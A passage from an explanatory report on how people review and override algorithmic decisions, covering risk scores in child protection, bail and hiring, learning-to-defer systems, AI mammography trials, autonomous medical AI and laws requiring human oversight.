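The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They investigated about the same share of the families who should have been in the top bands whatever score they saw, as they would have if they had ignored the scores and read the records themselves. But the program had changed their behaviour somehow, because they investigated 71% of these families after its introduction and 58% of comparable families before.

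The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because some records had changed since the call. In some cases, for instance, the agency had identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

Case review is also good at catching this kind of fault, because workers could look up the facts that the program had wrong. They might not have caught a misleading pattern like the asthma rule. The workers had learned to judge calls before the program existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

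Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They calculated that decisions based on the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole case and allowed for the score's limitations. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, since the calculation can't show which of the extra investigations would have protected a child.

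### Trials in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers discuss each report and decide together. For a randomly chosen half of the families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial included 4,681 children. To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not anybody investigated the family.

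Children whose families had a visible score later averaged 0.15 hospital visits for injuries, 29% fewer than the 0.21 average for the others. This result comes from the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. The researchers hadn't planned to restrict the analysis to this group, but they report similar results for the full sample. Visits that doctors explicitly coded as maltreatment were too rare to show a clear difference.

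The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and having it didn't lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children, so the improvement didn't come from following the score. But when the teams had the score, the children they didn't investigate came to less harm, and investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. The program based the score only on the family's history, not the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of that history let the teams concentrate on the current situation. The teams' notes offer some support for this, since they mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events slightly more often when the teams had the score.

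The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the children whose teams had no score. They imagined that the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores:

- Where the team had made the same choice, they used the child's actual outcome.
- Where the team had investigated and the score would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the score.
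- Where only the score would have led to a visit, they tried a range of possible benefits.

Even with this advantage, the score alone did slightly worse than teams that had the score, unless a visit prevented an implausible amount of harm. The difference could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills say more firmly in the summary of their revised version that people with the score "outperformed" the algorithm alone.

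When teams in the trial couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when they could see it. The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

In a newer trial in Northampton County, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomly chose which of 4,752 referrals supervisors would see with a risk score. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer of the children had later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no sign that the score widened racial disparities. Some of the fall in reports may reflect the foster placements, since a child who has left home is less likely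 to be the subject of a new report about her parents.

### Bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. A program rates each defendant's risk from 1 to 6, using facts such as age and earlier convictions, and recommends jail for those in the top band. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

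A judge can depart from the score because she wants to release more or fewer people in general, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her ability to predict. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the score at her own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores

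Misconduct means a new arrest or a missed court date. A positive result means that her discretion made the decisions less accurate.

The second rate is unknown, because she jailed some of the people the score would have released. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random within a shift, so different judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, judges who release 90% of the defendants below a certain score see 15% of them commit misconduct, and judges who release 95% see 16%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimate of 17% for the whole group. The method is most reliable where some judges already release nearly everyone, because the line then doesn't have to extend far.

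On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if judges had followed the score. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

The more accurate judges had similar politics and experience to the less accurate ones, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the score about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on the information the score used. They seem to have differed in how they used information the score left out. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors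 such as race.

The less accurate judges were also easier to distract. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, they released fewer of their other defendants in the few shifts after a case in which someone awaiting trial had allegedly committed a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The more accurate judges did not react this way.

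The researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the best tenth and let only them override the score, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. A court could be fairly confident that it had some excellent judges without knowing which ones they were.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and his colleagues describe an experiment in which a judge received a risk score and a recommendation for randomly selected cases only. They call it the first real-world field experiment of its kind.

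Random selection deals neatly with the missing outcomes. Call a decision correct if the judge releases someone who won't offend or detains someone who would. In each group of 1,000 cases, let N be the number who would offend if released, R₁ the number she releases who do offend, and R₀ the number she releases who don't. Then:

correct decisions = R₀ + (N − R₁)

Nobody knows N, but random selection makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group from the other:

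gain from the score = (change in R₀) − (change in R₁)

If, out of every 1,000 defendants, the judge releases 640 harmless people and 160 offenders without the score, and 650 and 140 with it, the score has added 30 correct decisions, because the judge released 10 more harmless people and 20 fewer offenders. This calculation doesn't require guessing what the jailed defendants would have done.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which develops this method, found that the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Used alone, the recommendations generally did worse than the judge, although the method gives only a range of possible results for them.

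This result seems to contradict the findings about the 62 judges, perhaps because this trial had only one judge, who may have been unusually good. The studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues moved the score's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested how well the score ranked defendants. Imai's team tested the recommendations as they stood, so a badly placed cut-off would have made them look worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, concludes that the scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions.

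### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could still hire whomever they wanted. The researchers couldn't observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so they compared managers with one another. If managers overruled the test because they knew something useful, those who overruled it most often should have made hires at least as good as other managers' hires.

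Managers who overruled the hiring test more often hired worse people on average, from similar groups of applicants. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test out of bias or error, and not only because they knew more about the applicants. This is evidence against frequent overruling, but it doesn't show that managers should never overrule the test. The firms judged success mainly by how long workers stayed, and a manager might reasonably accept someone who will leave sooner if she is much better at the job.

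### Why some reviewers did better

| Reviewers | What they knew that the score left out | What they could learn about results | Other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-protection workers | The new allegation and details of the family's situation | What investigators found, if they investigated | Obeying rules on what to investigate, and sending visits where they would help |
| Bail judges | Details of the charge, homelessness, signs of mental illness | Misconduct by people they released | None that the law allows |
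| Sentencing judges | The circumstances of the crime | Later crimes, often after years | Fair punishment |
| Hiring managers | Impressions from meeting the applicant | How long the people they hired stayed | Possibly the quality of the work |

All of these reviewers had information that the score didn't include, so having it can't be enough to improve decisions. The quality of the information probably matters more. A new report that a child has bruises is often the most important fact in the case, and the Colorado program left it out by design. Bail judges had less to add, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally took less than five minutes. An impression from a job interview may be even less useful.

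Feedback explains the pattern less well. Managers could see when their hires quit, yet those who overruled the test most still made worse hires. The better bail judges had no more experience than the others, which suggests that judges don't learn from experience when to depart from a score. But none of these studies tested feedback directly, and all the reviewers lacked feedback on the people they had turned down or locked up.

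### Overrides that serve another goal

An override may look like an error only because the score reflects just one of the official's goals. Suppose a 19-year-old man and a 45-year-old man commit the same crime, and a risk score puts their chances of reoffending at 40% and 25%. A judge who sends only the older man to prison has made a mistake if the aim is to prevent crime. But she may think the younger man is less to blame, and the law lets her take that into account.

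Virginia gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for serious crimes. According to Stevenson and Doleac's working paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But they were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

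Judges in Virginia had explicit instructions that the scores should lower the prison population, according to the summary of a 2021 lecture by Stevenson published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), but there was no net reduction. In the final version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. They interpret the judges' systematic departures from the scores as a sign that the judges had other objectives.

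The scores therefore failed by their designers' standard, but this doesn't prove that the judges predicted badly. A fair test would have to measure everything the judges were trying to achieve. Bail is easier to evaluate because the judges in the mid-Atlantic study are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether judges cared more about one kind of misconduct, and found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones.

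The Colorado score predicted foster care, not whether a visit would help. Among children with the top score of 20, those whom teams didn't investigate came to far more harm than average when the teams didn't have the score. Teams that had the score still didn't investigate many high-scoring children, but those children came to little or no more harm than average. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have increased investigations by a fifth, for a comparatively small benefit.

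Reviewers also have goals of their own, such as avoiding blame. Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article about this research, explains that decisions changed even when the predicted risk stayed the same. The recommendation gave judges no new facts about the defendant, but Albright suggests that it protected them from blame if the decision went wrong.

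Elections seem to have a similar influence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to their usual habits. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra public scrutiny made the judges follow the score more often without making their decisions noticeably safer.

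## Which cases should go to a person and which to the model?

The judges, social workers and hiring managers could overrule the score in any case. Under deferral, a person sees only the cases that the model passes on, so she has fewer to read. In the rest, she can't overturn the model's correct answers or fix its mistakes.

### The basic rule

A system should pass a case to a person when:

model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

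The expected loss is the probability of each possible mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. The cost of review includes the person's time and any delay for the patient. If all mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is simply the probability of being wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the rule in mathematical form. Let x stand for the findings in a case, Y for the right answer, M for the person's answer and c(x) for the cost of asking her. The model gives the answer y that it considers most probable, so the system defers when:

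1 − max P(Y = y | X = x) > P(M ≠ Y | X = x) + c(x)

Mozannar and Sontag prove that when review costs nothing, no rule makes fewer errors than sending a case to a person whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right. The proof assumes that the system knows the true probabilities of each being right, which no real system does.

Suppose that a model is right in 95% of 800 cases and 60% of another 200, and that a person is right in 85% of both groups:

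| | Correct in the 800 | Correct in the 200 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Person alone | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Model decides the 800, person the 200 | 760 | 170 | 930 |
| The same, but the person is only 60% right on the 200 | 760 | 120 | 880 |

Deferral adds 50 correct decisions to the model's total. For each deferred case, the probability of an error falls from 40% to 15%, so deferral is worthwhile if a review costs less than a quarter as much as an error. A person who reviewed all 1,000 outputs and caught half of the model's 120 errors could match this result only if she wrongly overturned no more than 10 of its 880 correct answers, or 1.1%. She would also have to read five times as many cases.

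The main risk, shown in the last row of the table, is that the hospital pays for 200 reviews and gains nothing because the person is no better than the model on the hard cases. A blurred scan, for example, is hard for both to read.

When some mistakes do more harm than others, a doctor's review can be most useful for cases where the model's predicted probability is far from 50%. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation, the model should clearly recommend surgery at a 50% probability of cancer, with an expected loss of 0.5 needless operations. At 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 whether or not it recommends surgery, and no other probability gives a higher loss when the model makes the better recommendation. If the doctor is equally reliable at every level of risk, her review helps most for patients near 10%.

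### How systems learn when to defer

The simplest systems send a case to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, show that this makes sense only if the person is equally good at every kind of case. They give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide these cases even when its confidence is low.

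A system therefore needs to learn about the person as well as the model. Its training data consist of past cases with the findings, the person's decision and the right answer. In one method that Madras and colleagues tested, the program sets two thresholds on an existing model's score. The model classifies cases below the lower threshold as "no disease" and cases above the higher one as "disease", and passes the rest to the person. The program chooses the thresholds that give the best final decisions, including those the person makes.

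Mozannar and Sontag train the model together with the rule for when to defer to a person. Their program treats "ask the person" as one more possible answer, and rewards that answer in training cases the person got right. Training can then focus the model on cases the person gets wrong. They tested this on small pictures of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert who recognised five kinds perfectly and guessed at the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, the model and expert together were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when the program learned about each separately.

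Combining two decision-makers can make errors less fair. In one test, a model wrongly flagged harmless tweets as hateful or offensive more often when they appeared to be in African-American English, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for a simulated reviewer, but it grew to 45 points when the system gave each tweet to whichever of the two was more confident.

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented with Google Research. It works with an existing diagnostic model and learns from the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in each past case. For a new patient, it uses the confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model or hand the case to a clinician, according to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC would have cut false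 alarms by 25% compared with the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers. It would also have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of the five commercial models tested. Google DeepMind called the setting hypothetical because CoDoC made no decisions about these patients' care.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) later tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A system that could choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist also scored 92.0%, so this simple form of deferral did not improve on the AI alone. When the system could also choose a radiologist with AI help, it scored up to 97.5%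 and passed 38% of the decisions to radiologists.

One of the best versions used only the condition being checked for, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. If that result holds up, a hospital could print the rule on a card listing who should judge each condition. The result also qualifies the advice from Agarwal and colleagues that hospitals should rarely give a case to both a radiologist and an AI, since AI help was useful here for some conditions. But Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' answers into one imaginary reader, and they picked the best of many versions on a small set of images. Simple deferral did beat the AI and the radiologists on two larger datasets, but Sun and colleagues simulated the AI's answers in those tests.

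### Deferral changes the reviewer's work

The basic rule treats a person's accuracy on a case as fixed, but it may depend on which other cases she receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral systems send people a disproportionate share of the cases that are rare in the systems' training data. When three systems could send a person about 10% of chest X-rays, they sent 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

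Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People whose pictures were mostly of one kind made more mistakes on that kind than people with an even mix. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt correct answers. In the baggage experiment described earlier, by contrast, people missed the rare items. The galaxy study didn't involve experts, and its explanation comes from exploratory analysis. But if an uneven mix of cases lowered the person's accuracy in the worked example from 85% to 75%, the gain from deferral would shrink from 50 correct decisions to 30.

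People's accuracy also changes as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) proposes a system that tracks a person's recent results and sends them fewer cases when they are likely to do badly. This requires knowing soon after each decision whether it was right, which is often impossible in medicine.

### The blind spot

Deferral fails when a model is confident for the wrong reason. In an earlier invented example, a model estimated an asthmatic patient's risk of death at 0.9%, although her risk at home was about 4%. A system that defers only uncertain cases would treat her as clearly safe and send her home without asking a doctor.

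A system that learns from doctors' past decisions which cases to send them could make this worse. Suppose a doctor calls an asthmatic patient high-risk, the model calls her low-risk, and she survives because she receives intensive hospital treatment. In the training data, the doctor will appear wrong and the model right. After many such cases, the system will learn that doctors are too cautious about asthmatics and leave these patients to the model, even though it is the doctors who understand the danger. Confounding by treatment would then bias the deferral rule as well as the prediction.

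### Checking the cases that the model keeps

In the worked example, the model makes 40 errors in the 800 cases it handles alone, and nobody sees them. One safeguard is a random audit, in which the hospital picks some of these cases by chance, whatever the model's confidence, and has an expert judge them. The expert should judge each case before seeing the model's answer, to avoid automation bias.

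Suppose a fault affects a share q of the cases the model keeps. The probability that an audit of n cases includes at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the fault affects 1% of cases, the hospital has to audit about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. If the expert recognises the fault only half the time, the hospital has to audit about 600 for the same chance of catching it. In the worked example, auditing 5% of the model's 800 cases means 40 extra readings for every 1,000 patients, so the hospital would see about 7,500 patients before it had audited 300 cases. An audit on this scale can catch a common fault fairly soon, but a rare one might harm many people first.

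Audits also show how well people would do on the cases the model keeps, which is information needed to update the system's deferral rule. Adding audit cases to the reviewer's normal work would also give the reviewer a more balanced mix of cases. Somebody has to be responsible for the audits. In Gaube and colleagues' example about brain scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the model's performance.

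An expert auditing a model can find an error only if she has a reliable way to recognise it. To find the error in the asthma rule, she would have had to ask whether each patient could safely have gone home, not whether the patient survived in hospital.

A hospital can also refer all patients in certain groups to a doctor, regardless of the model's confidence. If 3.4% of pneumonia patients have asthma, referring all of them adds at most 34 reviews per 1,000 patients. This precaution takes little extra work and is useful when experts have found a suspicious pattern in the model but don't yet know how to correct it, as with chest pain and heart disease in the pneumonia data. It protects patients only if somebody has thought to include their group and their records mention the condition.

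Data from elsewhere can expose faults that the model's confidence and local audits don't reveal. For the asthma rule, though, the data would have to include asthmatics whom doctors had treated at home.

### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although most show no cancer. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI can decide how much human review each mammogram needs. The largest randomised test is the Swedish MASAI trial. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the trial's software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. The radiologists could also see what the software had found.

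The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95%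 confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, was just within that margin.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the difference in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers might have appeared at the next screening or later, or might never have caused harm. Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, told Clinical Services Journal that future screening rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks. The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced radiologists might do less well when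 reading alone.

MASAI reduced human review, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The ScreenTrustCAD trial came closer to testing the AI by itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in that trial, AI reading alone led to about as many detected cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But a group of radiologists discussed the mammograms that the AI flagged.

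### A larger study without random assignment

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert called the "safety net" appeared. The radiologist then looked again and accepted or rejected the warning.

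An alert appears only after the radiologist has formed her own opinion, and only if the AI's assessment differs seriously from hers. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

These rates are less certain than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software. They used it more often for mammograms it had labelled normal, so the two groups differed. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of 8%. Adjusting for the radiologists and the AI's rating raised the difference to 17.6%, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. The researchers checked the adjustment in several ways, including a test with an imaginary intervention that correctly showed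 almost no effect, but only random assignment can balance unrecorded differences. The report also has no results on interval cancers, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, more than half of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had found only 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with this label.

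That number may understate how many cancers human readers could have found. Radiologists who saw the "normal" label may have looked less carefully, and they spent an average of 39 seconds on these mammograms and 67 on the others. Radiologists without the software found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that it would have labelled normal, nearly twice the rate. Chance or the radiologists' choice of when to use the software could explain some of the difference, but a hospital that plans to stop reading these images should first have people read a random sample without the label.

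*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimates from past mammograms that if radiologists had not read the 54% with the lowest AI scores, they would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they found at screening. That group also contained 74 of the 305 interval cancers, but radiologists had not found those at screening either.

### Systems that decide without routine review

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, was an early use of autonomous AI. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which gives a result from photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. In its main trial, with 900 diabetic patients in primary care, the system detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The trial tested the system without a reviewer, as hospitals would use it.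 Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. The others return for another test in a year, which gives a second chance to detect a disease that usually develops slowly.

Chest X-rays offer no such second chance, because a patient may have an X-ray only when she is already ill. ChestLink, a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read all the others. In a test on past X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients, ChestLink wrongly cleared about 1% of the abnormal images. Because it requires high confidence, it cleared only 28% of the normal images. Most of the patients had some abnormality, so radiologists would have had only about 8% fewer X-rays to read.

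Utah began a trial of automated prescription renewals in January 2026. A chatbot from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the chatbot can't start a new treatment. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that it checks for reasons the drug might be unsafe and passes uncertain cases to a clinician.

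Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety. If doctors would approve 99% of renewals, a program that approved every request would match them just as often. The share of unsafe renewals that the system stops is a more useful figure.

Doctors review the chatbot's decisions for the first 250 patients. Even if they found no serious mistakes, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the formula used for audits. The 250 patients would also be spread over 192 drugs, giving little information about any one drug. AI Directory, a less authoritative source, says that doctors approve the first renewals in each group of drugs, which would be a stronger check, and that random safety checks follow.

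These checks matter because the chatbot relies heavily on what patients tell it. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Without those records, a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail could answer every question honestly and still get a drug that is no longer safe for her. Nothing in her answers would raise the chatbot's uncertainty and so trigger a referral to a clinician.

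## What human review does the law require, and does it work as intended?

Utah's trial is unusual because most laws on automated decisions require a person to be involved. These laws differ in what the person must be able to do, and they rarely specify how well the person must do it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

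- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (the article uses the term "automation bias")
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or override the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

The article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers should catch or how to measure it. Its provision on automation bias covers only awareness of the bias, which didn't protect the trained doctors in the ChatGPT trial. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also points out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. A developer can add an on-screen warning, but the hospital decides how many cases a doctor must review in an hour.

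The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches will get past both. The benefit shrinks if the same faces fool both people, or if one copies the other. National or EU law can waive the second check for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

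None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

### Credit scores that decide

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

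A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve every output. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

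The ruling also affects who has to explain the decision. As TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains, the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so an applicant who could question only the bank would never have found out. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

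The court therefore considered how much the score influenced the decision, not just whether an employee was involved. But strong influence doesn't show that the decisions are bad. A bank that almost always follows an accurate score may make better decisions than one whose staff often overrule it.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can check its reasoning. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation, which isn't legally binding. The software has to meet four conditions:

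1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or a radiologist's report.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

If a program meets the conditions, the doctor's own check replaces FDA oversight. The fourth condition requires only that the software be intended to let doctors review its reasoning. It doesn't require evidence that they do so or that they notice when the reasoning is wrong, and the heatmap experiments suggest that they often don't.

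The FDA's treatment of a program also depends on how urgent its prediction is. The agency says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary records, even one that gives a single answer, if it meets the other conditions. A program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours is still a regulated device.

The pneumonia tool of the 1990s would have been a borderline case. It used findings that a doctor could look up, and its short paper form would have shown her how each one counted. The neural network would have been less likely to meet the fourth condition. But doctors decide quickly whether to admit a patient with pneumonia, so the FDA might have regulated either version.

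### Doctors who deny insurance claims

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must first consider the patient's medical history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. The law doesn't require the same review for approvals, so it directs reviewers' time to the decisions most likely to harm patients. It sets no minimum time for a review.

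In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the test or treatment. Doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' records.

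At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. If the doctors spent even one minute reading each claim, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or about 14 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software that didn't use AI, helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures, and didn't deny anybody care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still receive the bill. If the software only compares codes with a list, most of the medical judgment goes into writing the list. Experts could review that list once, as they would a readable model, but only someone who opened a patient's record would find that her bill left out the diagnosis that justified her test.

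Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans had promised them a doctor's judgment. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether Cigna had done anything wrong.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Cigna had a doctor approve every denial, which would satisfy a rule that asks only for a person's involvement. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that the problem goes beyond such obvious rubber-stamping. His argument has four steps:

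1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. These policies assume that people can do this, and rarely cite evidence.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do it reliably.
4. The requirement therefore makes flawed systems look safe without making them safe, and moves blame from the people who chose the system to the person who operates it.

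Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined "meaningful", but they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that officials often disagree with algorithms wrongly, that explanations can make people trust bad advice more, and that people rely too much on automated advice even after training.

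Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them.

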